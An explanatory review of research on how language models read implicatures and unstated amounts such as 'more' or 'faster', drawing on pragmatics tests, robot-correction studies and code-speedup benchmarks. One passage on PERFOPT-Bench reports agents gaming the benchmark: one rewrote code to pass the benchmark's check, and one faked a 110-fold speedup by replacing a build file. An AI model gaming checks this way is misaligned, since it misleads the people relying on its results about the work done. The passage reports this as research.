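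*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) collects 271 implicatures with cancellations like this one. A model counted as recognising an implicature if it gave "True" a higher probability than "False" when asked about it. The table compares the best models with groups of people who rated the same items.

| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
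|---|---|---|
| "Some" in recorded phone calls | 100% | 100% |
| Newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Short invented dialogues | 91% | 81% |
| Longer exchanges in recorded phone calls | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score for "some" is weak evidence that the models reason about the speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every item right when asked only whether the conclusion was true, without seeing the speaker's sentence. They could have been relying on a general expectation that "not all" statements are true.

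A harder test required models both to recognise the implicature and to lower its probability after the cancellation. The best model, Qwen3 32B with thinking, succeeded on only 40 per cent of the longer exchanges, compared with 72 per cent for people.

GPT-5.4's confidence in an implicature seemed slow to change. When an irrelevant remark followed the implicature in these exchanges, its confidence stayed the same 96 per cent of the time. When the remark should have changed its confidence, it did so correctly only 32 per cent of the time, whether the remark weakened or strengthened the implicature. However, the researchers estimated confidence from ten answers. If all ten were already "True", a strengthening remark couldn't raise the score, so the 32 per cent may partly reflect the method.

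An owner who says "Get more followers. Even one would do" also cancels an implicature. The owner could cancel it less directly, for example by mentioning that a sponsor will pay any account with more than 1,240 followers. The results suggest that a model might miss the indirect version, but they come from tests on statements about facts, and a request gives the listener different reasons to think that one follower is too few.

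### More thinking, fewer implicatures

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called thinking, before they answer. Users can often limit this thinking or switch it off. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used these controls to study how thinking affects implicatures. They kept each model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed and changed only the amount of thinking, because comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would mix the effects of thinking with those of different training.

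Theories of how people draw implicatures suggest conflicting predictions about whether language models will draw more of them when they think longer. One theory is that implicatures take effort. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" as a bad description respond more slowly than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure. If models are similar, more thinking should lead to more implicatures. A rival theory is that listeners infer "not all" from "some" by default, then cancel the inference if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. In that case, more thinking could lead to fewer implicatures.

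In a typical test, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the researchers ask the model whether it would infer that the speaker thinks some of the boys don't. A "yes" counts as the pragmatic answer and a "no" as the literal one. The model answered with thinking off, with its thinking cut short at a fixed length, or with its thinking limited only by a maximum of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

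Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four became less literal, one changed only when the answers were "yes" and "no", and five showed no significant change. The table shows how the percentage of pragmatic answers changed from the least thinking to the most for some of the open models and some that the researchers reached through an online service.

| Model | "some" | "or" | Pairs such as "good" and "excellent" |
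|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −20.0 | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 |

Thinking often made models more likely to infer "not excellent" from "good" (last column), so it doesn't make them literal about everything. Some small models, though, became more literal here too.

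Inferences that depend on context also tended to improve with thinking. Qwen3-8B became 10.7 points more accurate at interpreting figurative language and 17.5 points more accurate on a set of indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to a question about wanting a new challenge. None of the 14 models tested on the indirect answers became significantly worse.

### Cutting the reasoning short

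To find out when a model's answer changes, Kou and colleagues cut off its thinking text at different points, such as after 32 or 128 tokens, and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 35.8 per cent of the time with no thinking text, 52 per cent after 128 tokens, and 1.1 per cent after the full text. In about two thirds of the texts, at least one early cut produced the pragmatic answer even though the final answer was literal.

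The paper takes its title from this pattern, in which the models seem to entertain the implicature and then cancel it. Not all of them showed the early rise, and Qwen3-32B, for instance, only became more literal as it went on. The method is limited because forcing an answer interrupts the model. It shows what the model would say at that point, but not necessarily how it was interpreting the sentence.

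The researchers had expected Qwen3-8B to change its answer after phrases such as "technically" or "strictly speaking", but these phrases came before the change in only 20.6 per cent of the texts in which the answer changed. They were just as common in texts where the answer stayed the same.

Some of the models' literalness comes from training and appears even when they answer without thinking. The developers of OLMo-3, an open model, released versions from several stages of its training. The base version favoured the pragmatic reading of "some" 75.6 per cent of the time, and this fell to 39.7 per cent after training on examples of thinking. In Tülu-3, another open model, the main drop came when its developers trained it on preferences between answers. But training on reasoning doesn't always lower the rate. In a Qwen model trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 41 to 85.9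 per cent.

If the pragmatic answer appears early, one remedy is to use it. For questions about what a speaker believes when using "some" or "or", the researchers took the answer after 128 tokens. On one set of these questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 20.5 per cent. Most of the answers were still wrong, and someone has to recognise in advance which questions need the early answer.

Starting the thinking text with a sentence about the speaker's intentions also helped, though less than the researchers predicted. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" from 0 to 12.8 per cent, while the rate with thinking off was 29.5 per cent.

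### Why Claude and DeepSeek differ

The most important exceptions are two of the more recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which became more pragmatic about "some" with thinking on, by 8.9 and 16.9 points respectively. However, Kou and colleagues tested these two only with yes-or-no answers, a format that can be misleading.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave pragmatic answers to yes-or-no questions about "some" 21.2 points more often with thinking. But with thinking it also answered "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, leaving nothing to interpret. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, pragmatic answers to items with "some", "or" and modal verbs fell by 13 points. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from a stronger tendency to answer "yes".

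The researchers also offered three answers: the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Sonnet became 5.1 points more literal about "some" in this format. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed with three answers, but it became slightly more pragmatic with both versions of the yes-or-no question, so its improvement may be real.

The three-answer format is an imperfect check, because the model has to judge whether "not all" follows from "some". Strictly speaking it doesn't, so the literal answer is arguably correct. In the yes-or-no version, the model has to judge what the speaker believes, which is closer to what an assistant needs to infer.

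GPT-5 became more literal with both formats. A growing preference for "yes" can't explain this, because that preference would have made GPT-5 look more pragmatic. GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but showed no clear change for "some". So the effect is common among open models, but thinking doesn't always produce it, and it may be weaker in newer systems. None of the models tested is from the current frontier generation.

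A literal answer is also sometimes better. If a colleague has checked every test and says "Some of the tests failed", we can reasonably infer that some passed. If the colleague has checked only a few, the rest may have failed too. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios to test this distinction, and a panel agreed with the intended answer in all 24 scenarios it checked.

Most models made little use of what the speaker knew. With thinking, Qwen3-32B gave the pragmatic reading only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had checked everything. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, for which the difference was 84 points with little thinking and 62.5 points with a lot. More thinking therefore made this model worse at drawing the distinction on which Grice's explanation depends.

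### What thinking might do to "more"

Gradable adjectives are closer to the follower request than "some" is, though plain adjectives such as "good" aren't comparatives either. Kou and colleagues reported the adjective results separately for nine models that they accessed through online services. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro significantly more pragmatic about these adjectives, and it made none of the nine significantly more literal. The same doubts about yes-or-no answers apply here.

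There doesn't appear to be a published test in which a model judges how big a change someone means by a bare "more" or "faster". The benchmark *More or Less Wrong* (2025) has 300 comparison problems, mostly about money, distance and time, but the answers are only "more", "less" or "equal". *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?* (2025) tests whether a model infers from a sentence such as "There are more than three apples in the boxes" that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, but the sentence states its baseline.

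Without a direct test, one can only guess how thinking would affect a model's interpretation of "get more followers". Inferring that 1,241 isn't enough depends on the owner's purpose, so it is similar to understanding an indirect answer, which thinking usually helped with. Inferring that the owner doesn't require the maximum depends partly on the owner not having said "as many as possible", so it is more like inferring "not all" from "some", which thinking often made models less likely to do. A model that thinks for longer might therefore be better at recognising that a gain is too small, but less likely to infer that the owner doesn't require the maximum.

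Researchers could test this fairly easily. They could describe the owner and the account to people and models, then ask for the smallest gain that would satisfy the owner and the largest that the owner probably has in mind. Both numbers matter because a model could easily get one right and the other badly wrong. Researchers could also vary how long the models think.

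## What amounts language models choose when they act

A language model can answer a question about "more" without settling on an amount, but it has to choose one when it sets a budget, moves a robot's arm or rewrites a program, even if only by deciding when to stop. Researchers have studied such choices in several settings, though hardly ever with a bare "more" or "faster" whose intended amount they knew.

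### Ten words for an increase

The most direct evidence comes from Daniel Tabach's *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, which tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acts on words such as "slightly" and "drastically". The model decided how people in a simulated job divided their time among three tasks. The shares had to total 100 per cent, and the model could change them only by calling a tool with exact numbers.

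In one condition, the instruction was "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", with one of ten words in the gap. In the other, the instruction first stated the current share, which was one of ten values from 0 to 89 per cent, and then asked for an increase using one of the same words. Tabach ran each combination 30 times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A few control prompts that named an exact number brought the total to 6,620 runs. The results below are for a temperature of zero, and the higher temperature gave the same overall pattern.

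When the model didn't know the current share, the ten words produced only five different medians. The model chose 50 per cent in every run for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". The five stronger words had medians of 60, 65 or 70 per cent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70. "Moderately" had the lowest median, 45 per cent, perhaps because the model took it as advice to be moderate.

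So the model separated weak words from strong ones but made few finer distinctions. It also had no baseline from which to measure an increase, so it may have picked the middle of the range. If the architects had been spending 10 per cent of their time on innovation, 50 per cent would be a fivefold increase, far more than "slightly more", and if they had been spending 60 per cent, it would be a cut.

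When the instruction gave the current share, that starting share by itself accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the ranked results, and the word for 8 per cent. This comparison understates the word's effect, because the results were final shares, not increases. A model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would still produce final shares that depended mostly on the starting share, since the starting shares differed by up to 89 points.

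Comparing the words at the same starting share is a fairer test. From 0 or 5 per cent, the stronger words led to final shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. From 50 per cent, the gap was 5 points. From 75 per cent, there was no gap, and the median final share was 80 per cent for all ten words. A manager who asked for a drastic increase would be surprised to get the same 5 points as one who asked for a slight increase. It makes sense for increases to shrink when there is less room for them, but there was still room above 80 per cent.

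The form of the starting number also seemed to matter. The model tended to choose round shares when it started from 10, 25 or 50 per cent, but made awkward changes, such as 16.4 points, when it started from 18, 32 or 53 per cent. This looks like a granularity effect, where a precise number in the request leads to a precise number in the action. Tabach noticed the pattern by looking over the results and hasn't tested it formally.

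### "Significantly" at 89 per cent

When innovation already took up 89 per cent of the architects' time, the model often acknowledged the request but didn't call the tool, usually on the grounds that the shares had to add up to 100 per cent.

| Word | Runs without any change, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | 0 each |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 30 each |
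| dramatically | 29 |
| drastically | 2 |

Doing nothing is a defensible response to "significantly", because the word sets a minimum. If no significant increase is possible, a tiny one doesn't carry out the instruction. By the same reasoning, the model should have done nothing when the instruction said "drastically". Instead it raised the share to about 91 per cent, close to the highest it could reach. Tabach suggests that it took "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", which can be satisfied however little room is left.

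If that is right, the model treated one word for a large increase as a request for the maximum but did not treat its near-synonym "dramatically" that way, a difference a user could not have predicted.

The experiment tested only one small model on one invented task, and only on increases. No people did the same task, so we can't say whether the model compresses these words more than English speakers do. The experiment also had no condition with a bare "increase innovation", so we can't tell whether "slightly" made the model choose 50 per cent or whether it would have chosen 50 per cent for any increase. Tabach plans to add both the human comparison and the bare request. The bare request would come closer than any experiment so far to testing an unstated amount.

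### What a robot does with "move faster"

People often correct robots with comparatives, so roboticists have had to turn "faster" and "closer" into movements. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, collected pairs of robot movements, each with a phrase describing how the second differed from the first. They then trained neural networks to represent movements and phrases as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. Training made the difference between two movements point in the same direction as the phrase that described it. "Move faster" then becomes a step from the current movement:

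φ(improved movement) = φ(current movement) + ψ("move faster").

Here φ gives the embedding of a movement and ψ the embedding of a phrase. Training also pushes the length of every ψ towards 1, so the size of the step depends on the system's design and not on what the user said. Yang and colleagues tested whether the difference between the embeddings of two movements pointed roughly the same way as the embedding of the phrase. It did for 84.9 per cent of examples in one simulated environment and 82.9 per cent in another. Because this test checks only direction, a robot could score perfectly on it while making every movement far too fast.

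When a user asks for a correction, the robot doesn't actually construct a movement one step away. It searches a fixed set of movements for the one with the highest value of

ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ ‖φ‖),

where φ belongs to the current movement and φ′ to the candidate. If the candidates' embeddings are equally long, the winner is the one that lies furthest in the "faster" direction. The rule has nothing in it that would favour a moderate change, so in this respect it treats "faster" rather like "as fast as possible". What keeps the result reasonable is the choice of movements in the set, and the user's chance to say "slower" next time.

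The researchers also used comparatives to learn what a user wants in general, with reasoning close to Grice's. If someone says "move farther from the stove", the system infers that they would prefer a movement farther from the stove to the current one, and also to movements they could have requested with other phrases, such as a faster one. The user could have mentioned speed but mentioned distance, so distance probably matters more. This helps identify which quantity the user cares about, but not how much of it they want.

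Ten people tried the system with a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. They compared giving feedback in words with the usual method of watching two movements and choosing the better one. On average, they rated feedback in words 23.9 per cent higher, and each round took 11.3 per cent less time even though they had to type. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the system's time efficiency when they used words, compared with one when they chose between movements. Slightly more people found choosing convenient, at eight compared with six for words.

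In a separate task, the same people could correct one movement up to ten times, until they were satisfied. Repeated correction is a sensible way to handle an unstated amount, because a person who can't say how much faster the arm should go can usually tell whether it is now fast enough. It suits a robot arm that can repeat a movement in seconds, but it would work less well for an advertising campaign.

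Later systems use language models and have to deal more directly with how much to change. *OVITA* (2025) gives the example of "Stay at a larger distance from the cup", which one user might mean as a slight adjustment near the cup and another as a shift of the whole path. *Trajectory Adaptation using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that changes a robot's path by writing code. Its evaluation left out commands that lacked enough detail, so it provides little evidence about vague ones. Users could, however, correct the robot when it misunderstood them.

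In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot scratches, feeds or bathes a person, who can say things like "Move faster near my wrist". A language model then outputs a number for the size of the change, where 1 means no change. This improves on a fixed step because the number can depend on the words and the situation, but the model has to guess how much faster the person would like the robot to move against their skin.

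### How much faster counts as "faster"

Programming agents offer much more evidence about "faster", because researchers regularly test them on making code run in less time. To score an agent, researchers have to decide how much faster is fast enough, or how much credit each improvement deserves, and they have done this in very different ways.

PIE, a benchmark of short competition programs that Shypula and colleagues published in 2024, counts a program as optimized if it is correct and at least 10 per cent faster. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher threshold. It gives agents the code from before each of 102 improvements that expert programmers made to real software, and requires them to reach at least 95 per cent of the expert version's speed.

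SWE-fficiency, which also uses experts' improvements, has no pass mark. As Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, it divides the agent's speedup by the expert's and then combines these ratios across tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, do without an expert altogether. Their score for a correct program is the share of the original running time that the agent saved:

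score = 1 − (new time / old time), or 0 if the program is no faster.

Suppose a shop's web page takes 800 milliseconds to load and an expert has shown that it can load in 400. The table shows how three results would score under each rule, assuming the page still works correctly.

| Rule | 799 ms | 500 ms | 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | fail | pass | pass |
| GSO | fail | fail | pass |
| SWE-fficiency (ratio to the expert) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
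| Accelerate Bench (share of time saved) | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

All three results literally satisfy "make it faster". Under the GSO rule, the agent needs to get the page down to about 421 milliseconds and earns nothing for going further. The Accelerate Bench rule rewards every further gain, but by less and less. Going from 800 to 400 milliseconds earns 0.5, and going from 400 to 200 earns another 0.25.

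How well agents appear to perform can depend on the rule for passing. When Shetty and colleagues tested agents in 2025, the best one, which used Claude 4.0, passed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks. It would have passed 70 per cent if the rule had required only a correct program, regardless of speed. By April 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 41 per cent at the full mark.

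Which agent is better at making code "faster" can also depend on how much faster the user wants it. Liu and colleagues tested 16 recent agents on 32 scientific programs and reported how often each produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast as the original, and how often it produced one at least twice as fast. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra did better than the Chinese model Kimi K3 at the lower threshold, 75 per cent to 69, but worse at the higher one, 25 per cent to 41.

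These experiments also give a practical reason for a lower bound, because running times vary a little between runs of the same program. When Liu and colleagues timed the unmodified programs again, the results ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the original speed. An agent that did nothing could therefore appear to have made a program 1.7 per cent faster.

Many of the gains in SWE-Perf, another benchmark built from real improvements, are too small to measure reliably. Chen and colleagues replayed its 140 reference solutions three times on each of four types of machine. Only 48 were faster than the original code in every run, and the median change in running time was a 0.03 per cent reduction. If a programmer reports that a page is 0.1 per cent faster, the shopkeeper could reasonably question whether it is faster at all.

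However, researchers choose these marks to separate strong agents from weak ones or to match what an expert achieved, and none came from asking what a user meant. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), software generated candidate tasks and made them harder, for example by raising the required speedup, until a trial agent passed only about 45 per cent of them. An expert then adjusted the marks to what was realistically achievable. This is a good way to test agents, but what a shopkeeper means by "faster" doesn't depend on how many agents can achieve it.

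The agents in *PERFOPT-Bench* also weren't told how much speedup they needed. They received a program and an instruction to improve a particular measure, which specified the quantity and the baseline but not the amount. An intern who has to get "more followers" is in a similar position, except that the benchmark has no limit above which a program counts as too fast.

### Agents that stop early

Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025), in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, found that agents often don't keep going even when someone explicitly asks for the maximum. This suggests that agents don't treat every comparative as a request for the maximum.

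The researchers had language models speed up loops, the parts of a program that repeat the same steps. In each round, the model proposed a way to rearrange the loops. A compiler, the software that turns code into something a machine can run, checked that the change was safe and reported how much faster the program had become. The researchers instructed the model to minimize the running time and told it that there was no limit on the number of rounds. The model could stop when it had no more promising ideas.

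The model often stopped too soon. Merouani and colleagues observed that it tended to stop either after a big improvement, apparently to avoid spoiling it, or after several failures in a row. Results improved when their program asked it to continue. The program had to push the model past its fifth attempt to quit before it did about as well as in a full run of 30 rounds. Longer runs did better still, with the typical speedup rising from 2.68 times at 30 rounds to 3.06 times at 75.

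This is good evidence against assuming that a language model will always maximize whatever it is asked to increase. But the analysis of quitting appears to rest mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and the instructions invited it to stop when it ran out of ideas. The model may have believed that no further improvement was possible.

Newer agents sometimes stop early too. Cui and colleagues let agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on two of their tasks until they stopped. Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had tried, and a new session continued from the modified program and the summary. In all eight trials, the second session sped the program up by a further 2 to 148 per cent. When the same kind of agent did both sessions, the gains were 15 to 79 per cent.

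The researchers call this a pilot. The second session added time and computing power, and they didn't check whether one longer session would have done as well. Still, the first sessions hadn't reached the maximum when they ended.

An agent may stop early for reasons other than restraint. An intern who stops at 1,500 followers because the owner will be happy with that number has interpreted the request, but an agent that stops because its last three ideas failed has only run out of ideas, and it might have stopped at 1,260 or at 15,000. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to vary what the user needs and see whether the stopping point changes, which neither study did.

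In the first round of tests, Cui and colleagues noticed that some of the same agents had also produced a few speedups too large to be plausible. In one case, the agent had worked out how the benchmark checked the program and rewritten the code to do well on that check. In another, an agent based on GPT-5.5 made a program appear 110 times as fast by replacing one of the files produced when the program is built. The researchers threw that result out.

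These agents raised the number without providing what it was supposed to measure. So the same type of agent can stop before it has found all the legitimate improvements and also accept an illegitimate one it comes across. Neither behaviour follows from the meaning of "faster", and a limit on the amount wouldn't have prevented the agents from accepting illegitimate improvements.

### What developers tell their models

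Developers have published guidelines on how literally a model should take a request. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider a person's underlying goals and unstated standards. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, without overstepping. They also advise models to ask a question when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and otherwise to make a reasonable guess and mention any important uncertainty.

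This guidance rules out stopping at 1,241 when the goal is "get more followers", because that reading is too literal. It probably also rules out spending the whole year's budget to reach ten million, because the owner never asked for that. It doesn't help a model choose between 1,400 and 1,800, and no general rule could, because the right number depends on the owner.

The guidelines also state what the developers want, and are not evidence of what their models do. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to make a "significant" increase, then went for the maximum when the word was "drastically", which suggests that a model can read one word too literally and still take too much liberty with another.

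### Asking instead of guessing

A model that can't work out the amount could ask the user for it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that current models are still unreliable both at noticing that a request lacks something important and at asking for it.

Their experiments show that guidelines can improve this. They used language models to write guidelines listing the details that matter for a particular kind of task, such as whether a function in a short program should change its input or keep a list in its original order. A model with these guidelines in its standing instructions could use them to spot missing details and ask the user about them. After ten turns of conversation, this raised the success rate by about 33 percentage points on programming problems with incomplete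 descriptions and by 14 points on a set of mathematical problems.

These are large gains, but the models in the study, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B, are well behind current ones, which may need less prompting. The study also used programming problems with definite details removed from their descriptions, which a user who knows them can supply. But an owner who asked for more followers may have no number to supply, so the assistant would do better to ask what the followers are for.

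The approach could still be useful for comparatives. A guideline for requests to speed up code might tell the model to find out which measure matters, its current value, what the code must be fast enough to do, and how much work the improvement is worth. The model could often find the current value itself and ask only about the rest.

Guessing has a drawback that users may not notice. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how a language model can take a term with several legitimate interpretations, including a vague word such as "tall", and settle on one without the discussion people would normally have about it. They argue that people tend to treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they might question a colleague's. This is a plausible reason for concern, but the argument is conceptual and the paper reports no measurements.

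They also accept that a model often has to choose a single interpretation to be of any use. An assistant that asked about every comparative would be exhausting. A model that chooses can avoid most of the harm by stating its assumption, for example "I aimed for a loading time under 500 milliseconds, because you mentioned that your competitor's page takes that long." The shopkeeper can then correct the assumption, which is much harder if the assistant reports only that the page is now faster.
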